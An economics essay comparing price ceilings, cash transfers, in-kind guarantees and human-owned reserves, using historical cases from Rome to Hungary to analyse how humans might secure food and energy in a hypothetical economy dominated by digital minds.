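In the third market, many farms compete, and each extra unit costs more to grow because it comes from poorer land. The first unit costs almost nothing and the fiftieth costs 50 dollars. Under a ceiling of 40 dollars, farms grow only 40 units.

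| Market | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, cost $20 | 40 units at $60 | 60 units |
| One seller, cost $50 | 25 units at $75 | none |
| Many sellers, rising costs | 50 units at $50 | 40 units, though people want 60 |

Buyers in the third market may not even save anything once their waiting time is counted. Some of them would pay 60 dollars for the last available unit, so if farms serve whoever waits longest, the queue can grow until the time people spend waiting is worth about 20 dollars a unit. They would then give up 60 dollars in money and time for something that would have cost 50 without the ceiling.

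A ceiling therefore works well when it is set between a monopolist's cost and the price it would otherwise charge, and the government has to raise the ceiling when the seller's opportunity cost rises. Demand for food as a whole responds less to price than demand does in this example, so a well-placed ceiling would mostly cut people's bills without greatly increasing how much they eat.

### Rome and revolutionary France

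In 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian set maximum prices for more than a thousand goods and services. The penalty for charging more, or for hiding goods to avoid selling them, was death. The Christian writer Lactantius reported that frightened merchants withdrew their goods, that shortages got worse, and that the law lapsed after much bloodshed.

Modern critics of price controls often cite this account, but Lactantius wrote it more than ten years after the edict and hated Diocletian, who had persecuted Christians. Nearly all the surviving copies of the edict come from the eastern provinces, so officials may never have published it in much of the west. Scattered prices in Egyptian papyri suggest that the edict did not stop inflation, but they can't show whether it made goods disappear from the markets.

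In May 1793 France's revolutionary government told each department to set a maximum price for grain. The limits differed, so grain moved to wherever the limit was highest. In September a national law, the General Maximum, capped the prices of most necessities at a third above their local 1790 levels, and wages at half above theirs. Officials searched farms and requisitioned grain. The government managed to feed Paris and its armies, and the paper currency recovered from about 22 percent of its face value in August to about 48 percent in December, though military victories also helped the currency. But many farmers hid grain, and people in cities queued for bread.

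Enforcement weakened after Robespierre fell in July 1794, and the government abolished the Maximum that December. Prices then soared during a bitter winter that followed a poor harvest, and in the spring hungry Parisians twice invaded the legislature. The worst hunger came after the ceilings ended, but by then the currency was collapsing and the ceilings had given farmers little reason to grow more.

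### Ceilings with ration books

In April 1942 the United States froze most prices at their highest level of the previous month. It rationed sugar, meat, gasoline and other goods with coupons, so a richer household could not legally buy a larger share. The official consumer price index rose about 7 percent between April 1943, when the government tightened the controls, and June 1946, when they lapsed. It rose about 18 percent over the next twelve months.

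The official figures missed much of what buyers lost. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Hugh Rockoff, a historian of these controls, describes butchers adding fat to hamburger, candy makers shrinking their bars and landlords refusing repairs. He thought this kind of evasion probably mattered more than outright black markets.

*Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (1987) found that British sellers evaded controls less than American ones. The British government controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products and spent relatively more on enforcement. A butcher can't easily pass off fatty meat when officials also decide what the slaughterhouse may sell. Rockoff concluded that a modern state can hold prices down even when demand far exceeds supply, but "only through a drastic regimentation of economic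 life," as quoted by FEE, a free-market think tank.

Sellers can defeat a price ceiling by withholding goods, as American ranchers did in 1946. They sold heavily during the summer weeks when meat had no ceiling, and many kept their cattle on the range after the government restored it. Butchers' shops ran out of meat shortly before a congressional election. In October President Harry Truman gave up and removed the ceiling.

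### Gasoline in the 1970s

The United States controlled oil prices again from 1971. After Arab producers cut off exports to it in late 1973, the country had about 9 percent less gasoline than usual, but the shortage was very uneven. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a February 1974 survey of filling stations, in which about 10 percent had run out of fuel and 28 percent were limiting purchases. In Connecticut and Massachusetts, more than 90 percent of stations had one problem or the other, while stations in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming reported neither.

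When prices are free to rise, a town short of gasoline can attract more by paying more. Under a price ceiling that is the same everywhere, a supplier earns the same revenue wherever it sends its trucks, so even a one-cent difference in delivery cost can decide where they go. Suppose ten towns each want 10 truckloads and only 91 are available. The supplier fully supplies the nine towns that are cheapest to reach, and the tenth gets one truckload.

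This is an extreme case, and federal rules that allocated fuel according to 1972 purchases also shaped the real pattern. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that sending gasoline to the wrong places cost consumers between 2.2 and 17.7 percent of what they had spent on it before the crisis. The shortage itself would have cost them about 2 percent even if the gasoline had been distributed perfectly. The range is wide because nobody knows how much drivers would pay for fuel when they have a third less than normal.

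The price ceiling on gasoline also made drivers wait in line. In spring 1980, some Californians could choose between waiting for cheap gasoline and paying more without a wait. In *Rationing by waiting and the value of time*, Deacon and Sonstelie (1985) used those choices to estimate the value of drivers' time at roughly their after-tax wage. In *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (1989), they estimated that queuing and related costs equaled 116 percent of the money the ceiling transferred from sellers to buyers. The figure can exceed 100 percent because drivers also spent effort and money to buy more at each visit.

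The controls also covered food. In the summer of 1973, they capped the retail price of chicken but not the price of feed. Albrecht and colleagues cite news reports that farmers killed about a million chicks that would have cost more to raise than they would have sold for.

### Supermarkets in Argentina

Argentina has often controlled the prices of selected supermarket products. Aparicio and Cavallo (2021), in *Targeted Price Controls on Supermarket Products*, compared daily prices and availability for controlled and uncontrolled goods. The controlled goods stayed on the shelves, although standard theory would lead most people to expect shortages. But the controls reduced inflation only slightly, and the effect reversed soon after they ended. Firms also introduced new varieties at higher prices.

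A later study, *Can VAT Cuts and Anti-Profiteering Measures Dampen the Effects of Food Price Inflation?*, used data from more than 3,000 supermarkets to examine a temporary cut in Argentina's sales tax on food and the price caps that followed when the tax returned. Chains that the government monitored passed on nearly all of the tax cut. Once the tax returned, the caps kept these chains' prices for capped goods persistently below the level before the cut. Unmonitored independent shops raised prices more when the tax returned than they had lowered them when it fell. A few large chains are much easier to monitor than thousands of small shops, so ceilings may work best where sellers are large enough to have market power.

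### Hungary's fuel and food caps

On November 15, 2021, Hungary capped the price of gasoline and diesel at 480 forints a liter, about 1.20 euros. The government at first gave filling stations no compensation, and the small payments it later made to independent stations did not cover their losses. In *The impact of a short-term fuel price cap on market prices*, Berezvai and Helfrich (2024) used prices in Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania to estimate what Hungarian gasoline would have cost without the cap. While the cap lasted, the pre-tax price was on average 21.5 percent below that estimate.

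Fuel consumption rose by around 25 percent, according to Euronews (2022), while foreign companies sent less fuel to Hungary because they had to sell it there at a loss. By early December 2022, imports had fallen by 30 percent and a quarter of the stations belonging to MOL, the dominant oil company, were empty, according to Times of Malta's *Fuel shortage in Hungary triggers panic buying*. A refinery was also closed for maintenance. The government ended the price cap on December 6, and pump prices immediately rose by as much as 46 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

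Over the next ten months gasoline cost 11.6 percent more than Berezvai and Helfrich's estimate of the price without a cap. They suggest that competition had weakened, because independent stations had lost customers and some stations had closed. If market prices had stayed constant, a driver who bought the same amount every month would in those ten months have lost about two-fifths of the savings from the cap. The driver would have lost the rest in a little over another year if the premium lasted, though nobody knew yet whether it would.

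In February 2022 Hungary also capped the prices of several basic foods, including flour, sugar, milk and chicken breast. By the end of that year food prices were about 45 percent higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise in the EU. Drought, expensive energy and a weak currency explain much of the increase. But the central bank's governor, usually an ally of the government, said the fuel and food caps had added three to four percentage points to overall inflation. Shops could recover their losses on capped foods by charging more for other goods.

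Hungary ended its food price caps in 2023. In March 2025 it began limiting large retailers' markups on 30 basic foods to 10 percent of what they paid. This *margin cap* lets the shelf price rise with the wholesale price, so a shop doesn't have to sell below what it paid, though 10 percent may not cover wages and rent. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary extends cap on markups until end of August* reports that, according to official figures, the cap cut the prices of those foods by an average of 19.3 percent, and that retailers warned rural shops would close.

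Annual food inflation in Hungary fell from 7 percent in February 2025 to 1.3 percent in January 2026, and the economy ministry gave much of the credit to the caps on profit markups, according to XpatLoop's *Profit Markup Caps Extended on Key Food & Non-Food Products in Hungary* (2026). Comparing the two rates doesn't show how much of the fall the caps caused. The European Commission has since taken Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the caps, according to CMS's *Three Recent Developments Shaping Hungary's Competition and State Aid Framework*.

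A digital monopolist that owned both the farms and the shops could get around a cap on the shops' margins by charging them a very high wholesale price, much as American holding companies overcharged their own utilities.

### Fuel ceilings in 2026

Several countries limited fuel prices after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel disrupted oil shipments. Thailand held diesel to 33 baht a liter until March 17. By then drivers were queuing across the country, and one station in Chiang Rai had received a third of its usual diesel delivery, according to Malay Mail's *Long lines at petrol stations in Thailand as shortages worsen* (2026). Officials blamed distribution problems and heavy demand at big-brand stations, and said the country had about 100 days of reserves. Both could be true, since people who expect a price ceiling to end have good reason to fill their tanks first.

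India's state-owned fuel companies kept pump prices unchanged from May into the autumn. They were losing about 5.3 billion rupees a day, according to a ratings agency cited in The Indian Express' *Capping fuel sales at pumps unacceptable, govt to tell private fuel retailers* (2026). Factories and hotels, which normally buy in bulk at market prices, began buying at the pump, where diesel was up to 50 rupees a liter cheaper. Two private companies responded by limiting how much each customer could buy, partly because exports and bulk sales paid better. The government said such limits were "not acceptable," although it had imposed one at the state companies' pumps in June.

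In Kenya, independent dealers accused wholesalers of charging more than the legal wholesale maximum, leaving the dealers to close or sell at a loss. Radio Generation's *Independent fuel dealers threaten supply halt over wholesale price dispute* (2026) reports their claim that stations were running out of fuel as a result. Albania sets wholesale and retail maximums together and revises them often. In November the maximums for diesel were 195 lek a liter wholesale and 207 retail, according to Albeu's *Transparency Board sets new price caps for diesel and gasoline* (2026). A ceiling that follows costs this closely is less likely to cause shortages, but it gives buyers little protection when costs rise.

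### The argument over emergency controls

Most economists oppose ceilings on goods that many firms sell. High prices encourage people to use less and producers to supply more, and a ceiling weakens both responses. In January 2022 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether controls like those of the 1970s could limit American inflation over the next year, and most of those with an opinion said no.

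Isabella Weber, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had reopened the debate a few weeks earlier with a newspaper article defending temporary controls on selected goods. In a 2023 paper with Evan Wasner, she argued that large firms normally avoid raising prices for fear of losing customers, but can raise them together in an emergency because each can see that its rivals' costs have gone up too. She also argues that a few prices, such as those of energy and food, affect nearly all others, and that temporarily limiting them would give governments time to release stocks and producers time to expand. Weber sat on the commission that proposed Germany's gas price brake, which left households paying the market price for part of their gas, so they still had a reason to use less.

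John Kenneth Galbraith, who ran American price controls early in the Second World War, wrote in 1952 that "it is relatively easy to fix prices that are already fixed." When a market has only a few large sellers, they already choose their prices and know their customers, so they can keep supplying everyone at a legal maximum. Nobody can do that in a market with thousands of small sellers.

A separate argument, based on fairness, doesn't depend on market power, but it supports rationing rather than a price ceiling alone. Albrecht and colleagues, who are generally critical of ceilings, cite Martin Weitzman's 1977 finding that rationing can distribute a good better than prices do when people's needs are similar but their incomes are very unequal. Human food needs are similar, and in a society with a digital majority, the gap between the incomes of people and digital minds could be enormous. A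 ceiling without rationing leaves the food to whoever queues longest or knows the seller.

Much of the disagreement is about whether high prices in a given emergency come from market power or scarcity. Weber's case for ceilings is strongest when sellers are large and the emergency is short. A price squeeze is a lasting rise, so a ceiling that gives only temporary relief would need to be combined with some other change while it is in force, such as people building their own farms.

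### What kept controls working

Wartime controls in the United States lasted longer than most, and they had several advantages. Ration coupons cut demand to the available supply, which a ceiling alone can't do. In 1974, by contrast, the government printed billions of gasoline coupons but never issued them, so drivers queued. The country had also entered the war with idle workers and factories left over from the Depression, and its farms could produce more food than before the war. The government subsidized producers of meat, butter and other foods whose costs had risen above the ceiling. Many people saw cheating as unpatriotic, and volunteers checked prices in local shops. Support for the controls faded within a year of victory.

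Digital minds could do some of this better. They could check every sale for overcharging and reduced quality, as the British tried to do with clerks, and they might build greenhouses quickly enough to provide spare capacity. But a ceiling that protected humans from digital sellers would have little natural support among a digital majority, because digital minds would not share the hardship. The minds monitoring sales would also have to be independent of the sellers, as with utility audits.

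Subsidies solve the cost problem for buyers only if somebody else pays for them. If food costs 50 dollars a unit to supply and the price ceiling is 40 dollars, supplying 60 units requires a subsidy of 600 dollars. Buyers pay 2,400 dollars at the shop, and if they also fund the subsidy through taxes, they pay the full cost of 3,000 dollars. The subsidy would still help poor people if richer people paid most of the tax, but humans as a group would gain only if digital minds paid part of the tax.

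### A duty to supply

A price ceiling doesn't require sellers to produce a set amount. If it applies only to what humans buy, sellers can move their resources to customers who pay the market price. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, which showed that when a government frees some markets and leaves others controlled, sellers can divert supply to the free markets until almost none is left for the controlled ones. If a power company can charge households at most 80 dollars per megawatt-hour and data centers will pay 120, it will sell to the data centers first. PJM's price cap avoided this problem because it covered capacity for all types of customers, but it still left the region short of reserves.

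Even a monopolist that would profit under a ceiling might stop selling to get rid of it, as the ranchers did. In the first example, the seller earns 1,200 dollars a year with the ceiling and 1,600 without it. If it discounts future profit at 5 percent a year, it would gain even by refusing to sell for nearly six years, as long as the ceiling then disappeared for good, and people with no other source of food would give in within weeks.

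A ceiling on food sold by digital minds would therefore need a legal *duty to supply*, which utilities usually have and farms don't. The duty would have to state a quantity, or sellers could meet it with a token amount. It would also have to set a minimum quality, or they could sell worse food, as wartime butchers did. And it would have to bind anyone who bought the land, or a farm's owner could escape it by selling the fields.

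Fines would not secure the supply if digital firms earned more from the land than they paid in fines. An authority that could take over the farm and run it would be a stronger threat, provided it had staff who could do the work. The law would still have to deal with sellers whose costs had risen above the ceiling. Courts might treat a duty to sell at a loss as taking the seller's property, as they did when regulators set utility rates too low. India left most of that loss with state-owned companies, which kept fuel pumps supplied at the capped price while private sellers tried to limit their sales.

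## Guaranteed food and energy compared with cash payments

A government can also help people obtain necessities without limiting what sellers charge. It can give people money, which economists usually recommend, or an *in-kind guarantee*, a right to a fixed quantity of a good such as rice or electricity.

### The case for cash

People know what they need better than officials do. If a family would have bought at least 20 kilograms of rice anyway, giving it 20 kilograms is as good as giving it cash, because it can spend the money it saves on something else. A family that wanted only 10 kilograms has to eat more rice than it would like or sell the rest, probably at a loss. Cash is also cheaper to deliver.

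*The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) examines a Mexican program that sent boxes of rice, beans, oil and other packaged food to poor villages. A box would have cost 206 pesos in local shops. Households would have eaten 116 pesos' worth of the food anyway. They ate another 35 pesos' worth because it came in the box, and presumably resold the rest. If they valued the 90 pesos' worth they wouldn't otherwise have eaten at a third of its price, as Cunha and colleagues assume, the box was worth 146 pesos to them.

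Buying and delivering the box cost the government about 180 pesos, so households got 81 centavos of value for each peso it spent. Some villages received 150 pesos in cash instead, at a cost of about 170, or 88 centavos per peso. The gap is small partly because the government bought the food wholesale.

Cash can also do more for nutrition. *Food Transfers, Cash Transfers, Behavior Change Communication and Child Nutrition* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy, 2024) found that in Bangladesh, cash combined with nutrition lessons reduced stunting (being far too short for one's age) by 7.8 percentage points. The other combinations in the study did not affect children's growth.

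The case for cash is weaker when food prices are unstable, when sellers have market power, or when officials can't tell who needs help.

### Who bears a price rise

Suppose a month's food for a family costs 200 dollars, and the government promises to cover it. Then the price doubles.

| What the government promised | What the family can get | What the government pays | Who bears the extra $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
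| $200 in cash | half the food | $200 | the family |
| $200, indexed to food prices | all the food | $400 | the government |
| The food itself, bought each month | all the food | $400 | the government |
| The food itself, under a long contract at $200 | all the food | $200 | the supplier |

In Sen's terms, the family's exchange entitlement under a fixed cash payment depends on the market price of food. If the price halved, the same payment would buy twice as much. A perfectly indexed payment is at least as good for the family as the food, because the family could switch to something cheaper and keep the difference. But real indexes are imperfect. If the price doubles in one town while the national index rises by only 50 percent, the payment rises to 300 dollars and buys three-quarters of the food.

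Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, tested whether this risk matters to poor households. They reasoned that food aid works as insurance if an extra rupee is worth more to a family when food is expensive. This isn't always true, because farm workers may earn more in those months. To gauge how badly families needed money, the researchers checked whether they met their minimum calorie needs. In a sample of more than 500,000 Indian households, 40 percent did not. When rice cost 10 percent more, the share of households meeting the minimum was 1.3 percentage points lower, equivalent to about 16 million people. The whole effect came from the poorer half of households.

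India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat far below the market price through more than 500,000 shops, and nearly a billion people are eligible. Its value to a family is the quantity the family buys multiplied by the gap between the market price and the ration price, so the value rises when food becomes expensive. Gadenne and colleagues used changes in states' rules between 2003 and 2012 to measure the program's effect. An extra 100 rupees of value, about what the average participating household received, raised the share of households meeting the minimum by 10.7 percentage points. It also weakened the link between rice prices and calories by 68 percent, and an extra 147 rupees would have eliminated the link.

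The system has lost a lot of grain to corruption, and older studies found little benefit. The evidence from later expansions is more favorable. *Food Transfers and Child Nutrition* (Shrinivas, Baylis and Crost, 2025) estimates that a 2013 law extending the rations prevented stunting in about 1.8 million children in the eight states studied.

Digital minds could probably calculate an accurate price index for every town every hour. This would remove much of India's reason for preferring rations, but it would not reduce market power.

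### How a seller absorbs a cash payment

The single seller in the price-ceiling example produces food for 20 dollars a unit and sells 40 units at 60 dollars each. Suppose the government gives the seller's customers 1,200 dollars in total, which makes them willing to pay 10 dollars more for each unit. If it instead brings in 20 units of food from elsewhere, worth 1,200 dollars at the old price, customers are again willing to pay more, but they need less from the seller.

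| Help | Price | Units people eat | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $1,200 in cash | $65 | 45 | $2,025 |
| 20 units of food | $55 | 55 | $1,225 |

The seller ends up with 425 dollars of the cash, more than a third of it. Competition reduces this amount. In the version of Cournot's model that Cunha and colleagues use, the same payment would raise the price by 10/(N + 1) dollars with N equal sellers, or 2 dollars with four sellers and less than 1 dollar with ten.

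A household that can buy food from only one seller could lose an entire cash payment to that seller. If the seller can already charge the household everything it owns for access to food, it can take the government's 1,200 dollars too. Free food lets the household refuse the seller's terms, but only if the food comes from another source. If the government buys it from the same monopolist, the government just becomes another customer. Food vouchers have the same weakness as cash, because they increase what people can spend without adding any food.

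Indexing a cash payment to food prices makes matters worse when a monopolist sells the food. If the payment rises by a dollar whenever the price of the food does, people never have to buy less, so the monopolist has no reason to stop raising the price.

### Isolated and connected markets

Researchers have measured how much cash raises prices in real markets. In the Mexican experiment, the government chose 208 villages at random and sent food boxes to half of them, cash to a quarter, and nothing to the rest. About 89 percent of households qualified. After one to two years, the foods in the boxes cost 3.7 percent less in villages that received them than in villages that received nothing. Cash had no detectable effect on prices on average.

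The difference between food and cash in their effect on prices came mostly from the poorer, smaller and more remote villages. In that half of the sample, cash raised food prices by about 1.5 percent. Cunha and colleagues took discounts on large purchases as a sign that a shop had market power. In villages with shops that gave such discounts, prices were 5.5 percent lower with food boxes than with cash, and in the others there was no difference. The gap was also large, at 6.3 percent, where local prices did not follow those in Mexico City.

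They estimate that cheaper food made the boxes worth an extra 14 percent to families in the less developed villages, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Families that grew food to sell did relatively better with cash.

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied much larger payments in a densely populated part of rural Kenya with a national highway running through it. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about 1,000 dollars each to more than 10,500 poor households, three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money, and chose a larger share of villages in some areas than in others to detect effects on neighbors.

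Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by slightly more in harder-to-reach markets. Households that received nothing spent 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar given raised local output by about 2.5 dollars, though this estimate is very uncertain.

The money probably raised output because local businesses had a lot of spare capacity. The average non-farm business had about two customers an hour, so it could serve more people without raising its costs much. Land was different because its supply was fixed. Residents' estimates of land prices rose by 9 to 14 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and land rents did not clearly change.

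Results from the Philippines are more worrying. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a cash program there raised stunting by 11 percentage points, from roughly 32 percent to 43, among children whose families did not qualify. These families faced higher food prices without receiving any money. The effects were larger in remote villages and lasted at least two and a half years. According to World Bank slides on the study, only perishable foods, which were rich in protein, became more expensive. Egger and colleagues put the increase at 5 to 7 percent for protein-rich foods.

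The payments in Kenya and the Philippines were similar in size relative to the local economy, so the difference in prices probably depended on how easily traders could bring in more food. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, an earlier version of the Philippine study, reports that the program raised the income of a village with a typical share of recipients by 15 percent.

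If digital minds had bid up the price of farmland everywhere, even a town with good roads could be like a remote village, because there would be no cheap food to bring in. Digital minds might also leave little land or machinery idle. In Song's model, a person's access to a fixed resource depends partly on their share of all purchasing power, so cash would help humans only if it raised that share.

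### Weitzman's comparison of rationing and prices

In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when equal rations of a good in fixed supply would come closer than prices to giving people what they need. He defined a person's need as the amount that person would buy if everyone had the same income.

Suppose there are 40 kilograms of food for four people. Two need 11 kilograms each and two need 9 each, and one person in each pair is rich.

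| Person | Need (kg) | Amount bought at the market price (kg) | Equal ration (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, needs more | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Rich, needs less | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Poor, needs more | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Poor, needs less | 9 | 7 | 10 |

Prices miss each person's need by 2 kilograms, and rations miss it by 1. Weitzman measured the error by squaring each miss and averaging the results, which gives 4 for prices and 1 for rations. If people instead needed 13 and 7 kilograms, equal rations would miss by 3 and prices would still miss by 2, so prices would do better. In general, prices do better when

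V(need) > B²p²V(λ)

where V is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between people, and λ is how much an extra dollar is worth to a person. B is how strongly purchases respond to price, and p is the price at which demand equals supply. Rationing therefore does better when people have similar needs and very different incomes. A higher market price also favors rationing, because it makes differences in income matter more.

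Food fits these conditions fairly well. Heat doesn't, because people's needs vary so much with climate.

The result assumes that somebody has already set aside the 40 kilograms, and does not cover how humans could get that much land or food from digital minds. Weitzman also warned that what happens to the money people pay "might just be the most relevant consideration of all." In a price squeeze, that money would go to digital sellers.

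He notes that letting people trade their ration tickets makes both buyer and seller better off by their own judgment, although the food may no longer go to those who need it most. Selling one week's surplus would do little harm. But people who sold a lifetime of rations would again have only money to rely on, so a guarantee meant to protect them from a price squeeze would have to forbid selling future years' rations.

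### Help that software cannot eat

Officials often struggle to find out who is poor. One answer is to offer something that only people in need will bother to collect, such as a box of lentils. Food would work even better for separating humans from digital minds.

Suppose eight billion humans lived alongside 800 billion digital minds, and the law promised every citizen, human or digital, 1,530 dollars a year, the cost of a healthy diet in a rich country. The payments would cost more than 1,200 trillion dollars a year, while feeding the humans would cost only about 12 trillion. The government could limit the cash to humans, but digital citizens might object that this was discrimination. It could instead give every citizen a right to food, which would benefit only those who eat, provided that digital minds couldn't claim the food and resell it.

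Digital minds don't need food, but they do use electricity. A guarantee of cheap power would therefore have to be tied to a human resident or an inhabited home. Otherwise, copies of a digital mind could open thousands of accounts to claim it.

### Free and subsidized energy

In 2003 South Africa introduced *free basic electricity*, usually 50 kilowatt-hours a month for a poor household. That is enough to run lights and a small television, iron a little and boil some water, but not to heat a home. The average price charged by Eskom, the national power company, rose more than fivefold between 2007 and 2023. A cash payment fixed in 2007 would have bought less than a fifth as much electricity by 2023, while a household with free basic electricity still got its 50 kilowatt-hours.

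The national government sends municipalities money for the program, but they can spend it on other things, and most of the households the program is meant for do not receive the electricity. Households that did receive it often couldn't use it during the country's rolling blackouts.

A *lifeline tariff* charges a low price for the first block of electricity or gas and a higher price for the rest. California introduced one in the 1970s. Households don't have to apply, but the tariff also helps rich people in small flats, can raise bills for large poor families, and gives nothing to people without a connection.

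Germany's *gas price brake*, which applied in 2023, subsidized a fixed amount of gas for each household, equal to 80 percent of its past use. For each kilowatt-hour of that amount, the state paid the difference between the supplier's price and 12 cents. If a household had used 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its supplier charged 20 cents, the state would pay 8 cents on 12,000 kilowatt-hours, or 960 euros, even if the household used less. Each kilowatt-hour the household saved would still cut its bill by 20 cents, compared with only 12 cents under a simple price ceiling of 12 cents.

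If the supplier's price doubled to 40 cents and the household used as much gas as before, the yearly bill would rise by 3,000 euros. The state would pay 2,400 euros of this and the household 600. Past use is a rough measure of need that allows for cold climates and badly insulated houses, but basing the aid on it also gives more money to people with large houses and heated pools.

Under the brake, a household that kept its use constant paid only a fifth of any price increase, so it had less reason to look for a cheaper supplier. German law therefore prohibited suppliers from raising prices without good reason, and the competition authority investigated dozens of them. A digital monopolist would also be tempted to raise prices, and a government that couldn't audit it would be committed to paying whatever it charged.

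### Who would owe the guarantee

The government is the most obvious guarantor of food for humans, but a digital electorate could repeal the guarantee, or keep it in law and never fulfill it. Bengal's government avoided its duty to provide famine relief in 1943 by never declaring a famine, so a guarantee should not depend on an official's declaration.

Courts can be reluctant to set an amount when a guarantee doesn't specify one. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to sufficient water. Residents of Soweto argued that Johannesburg's free allowance of about 25 liters per person per day was too small, and asked the courts for 50. In *Mazibuko v. City of Johannesburg* (2009), the Constitutional Court refused to set a quantity and ruled that the city's policy was reasonable. A guarantee would be easier to enforce if it stated how many kilocalories, liters and kilowatt-hours each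 person must receive.

How well a guarantee protects people also depends on the remedy when it isn't met. India's 2013 law entitles people who don't receive their grain to a cash allowance, so the guarantee turns back into cash when food is hard to get. A court would protect people better by ordering delivery from a particular farm or from stockpiles.

Another approach is to attach to the land a duty to supply grain. England did something similar in 1576, when Parliament required Oxford and Cambridge colleges to collect at least a third of the rent on their farm leases in wheat and malt, or in money at the current market price. Two centuries later, according to Adam Smith in *The Wealth of Nations*, this third was commonly worth almost twice as much as the other two-thirds, which means the price of grain had risen about fourfold against the money rents. This part of the rent kept up with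 prices because it was set as a quantity of grain, and because the colleges owned the land and English courts enforced their leases.

### What it would cost

If a hectare of wheat feeds 13 people, feeding eight billion people takes about 615 million hectares, less than two-fifths of the world's cropland. The rent on that area rises when land becomes more expensive, even though the area needed stays the same.

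| Rent per hectare, per year | Rent on the land for everyone's wheat |
|---|---|
| $400 (farm rent) | $250 billion |
| $5,000 (solar bid) | $3.1 trillion |
| $500,000 (solar bid after a hundredfold rise) | $310 trillion |

A government that bought food on the market would pay these rents through the price of food. A government that owned the land, or a landowner who owed grain, would pay nothing extra but would give up the rent that digital firms offered. If the digital economy had grown as fast as rents, the guarantee would take no larger a share of that economy's income than before. But any government, landowner or group of voters that ended the guarantee would gain a hundred times as much at the highest rent as at the middle one, so the guarantee would need stronger enforcement as land became more valuable.

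A right to adequate nutrition could cost less to guarantee than a right to wheat, because suppliers could use whatever method needs the least land instead of having to use wheat fields. Bacteria grown with solar power might feed 94 people per hectare, which would cut the highest rent bill in the table to about 43 trillion dollars. The law would then need to set a minimum quality for the food, as it would for a duty to supply under a price ceiling.

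The cost of guaranteeing energy depends mostly on whether the guarantee includes heat. South Africa's allowance of 600 kilowatt-hours a year costs 24 dollars at an electricity price of 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, and 321 dollars at 535 dollars per megawatt-hour, the price behind the highest land bids. At the higher price, heating the German house with 15,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity would cost about 8,000 dollars a year. A heat pump, which moves warmth in from outdoors, could cut that to around 2,700 dollars.

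## Human-held reserves and self-sufficient enclaves

A guarantee of food or heat fails when whoever owes it stops delivering. People would depend less on such guarantees if they stored food themselves or owned farms and power stations.

*Stocks* are stored goods, such as grain or heating oil, and usually last for months. *Owned production* means farms, waterworks and power stations that humans own while still trading with digital minds. A *self-sufficient enclave* makes everything its people need to live, so it could survive without trade.

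### How an unused reserve lowers prices

All three give people an outside option, so nobody has to pay a seller more than it would cost them to supply themselves. In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt argued that towns should have the right to set up their own electric utilities, even if few used it. He called this right a "birch rod in the cupboard" for private power companies.

In the price-ceiling example, a single seller makes food for 20 dollars a unit and charges 60. Suppose human-owned farms could produce the same food for 30 dollars a unit, and could make enough to feed everyone. The seller would then have to charge slightly less than 30 dollars to keep its customers. It would sell about 70 units instead of 40, and the human farms would sell nothing.

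A smaller reserve might not work. If the farms could produce only 20 units, the seller would earn the most by letting them sell all 20 and charging everyone else 50 dollars. If they could produce 28, the seller would earn more by undercutting them, and the price would fall to 30 dollars.

But people in this example buy much less when the price rises. If they instead needed 70 units and would pay up to 1,000 dollars for each, the human farms would need capacity for more than 69. With less, the seller could earn more by overcharging the few people the farms couldn't feed than by serving everyone at 30 dollars.

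### Feeding and heating a million people

Growing wheat for a million people takes about 77,000 hectares at the average world yield, or about 44,000 at China's wheat yield of 6 tonnes per hectare (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Bulletin on the National Summer Grain Output in 2026*, 2026). They also need land for beans, oil and vegetables, and some spare land in case of a bad harvest. The table uses rough assumptions for a temperate region.

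| What a million people need | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 100,000 hectares | about half the world average per person |
| Water for homes | 37 million cubic meters a year | 100 liters per person per day |
| Water for crops | up to 500 million cubic meters a year | none where enough rain falls |
| Electricity | 3 million megawatt-hours a year | two-thirds of it for heat pumps in 400,000 homes |
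| Land for solar panels | 3,000 hectares | 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare |
| Equipment | $10 billion | panels, backup power, heat pumps, waterworks, farm machinery, silos and a fertilizer plant |

If interest and wear come to 8 percent a year, the equipment costs 800 dollars per person each year. Suppose labor, seed and repairs cost another 1,000 dollars. Land at today's farm rent adds 41 dollars, for a total of 1,841 dollars a year. If these people could get the land and equipment, no seller could keep charging them more than that for food and heat for long.

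Once people have paid for the equipment, buying from a seller saves them only the running costs and the rent on the land, which come to 1,041 dollars. The seller would have to charge less than that until the equipment wore out. But keeping the equipment idle as a threat would cost each person 800 dollars a year, so using it and selling any surplus would often make more sense.

The cap on the seller's price rises with land rents, because people who buy their food can lease out their fields.

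| Rent per hectare, per year | Highest price for food and heat | Rent each person could collect | Cost after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,841 | $41 | $1,800 |
| $5,000 | $2,315 | $515 | $1,800 |
| $500,000 | $53,300 | $51,500 | $1,800 |

For landowners, the rent covers the whole increase. At the highest rent, leasing out 3,600 of their 103,000 hectares would cover all the other costs of supplying themselves. People without land would have to pay the full 53,300 dollars.

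### Grain stocks in China

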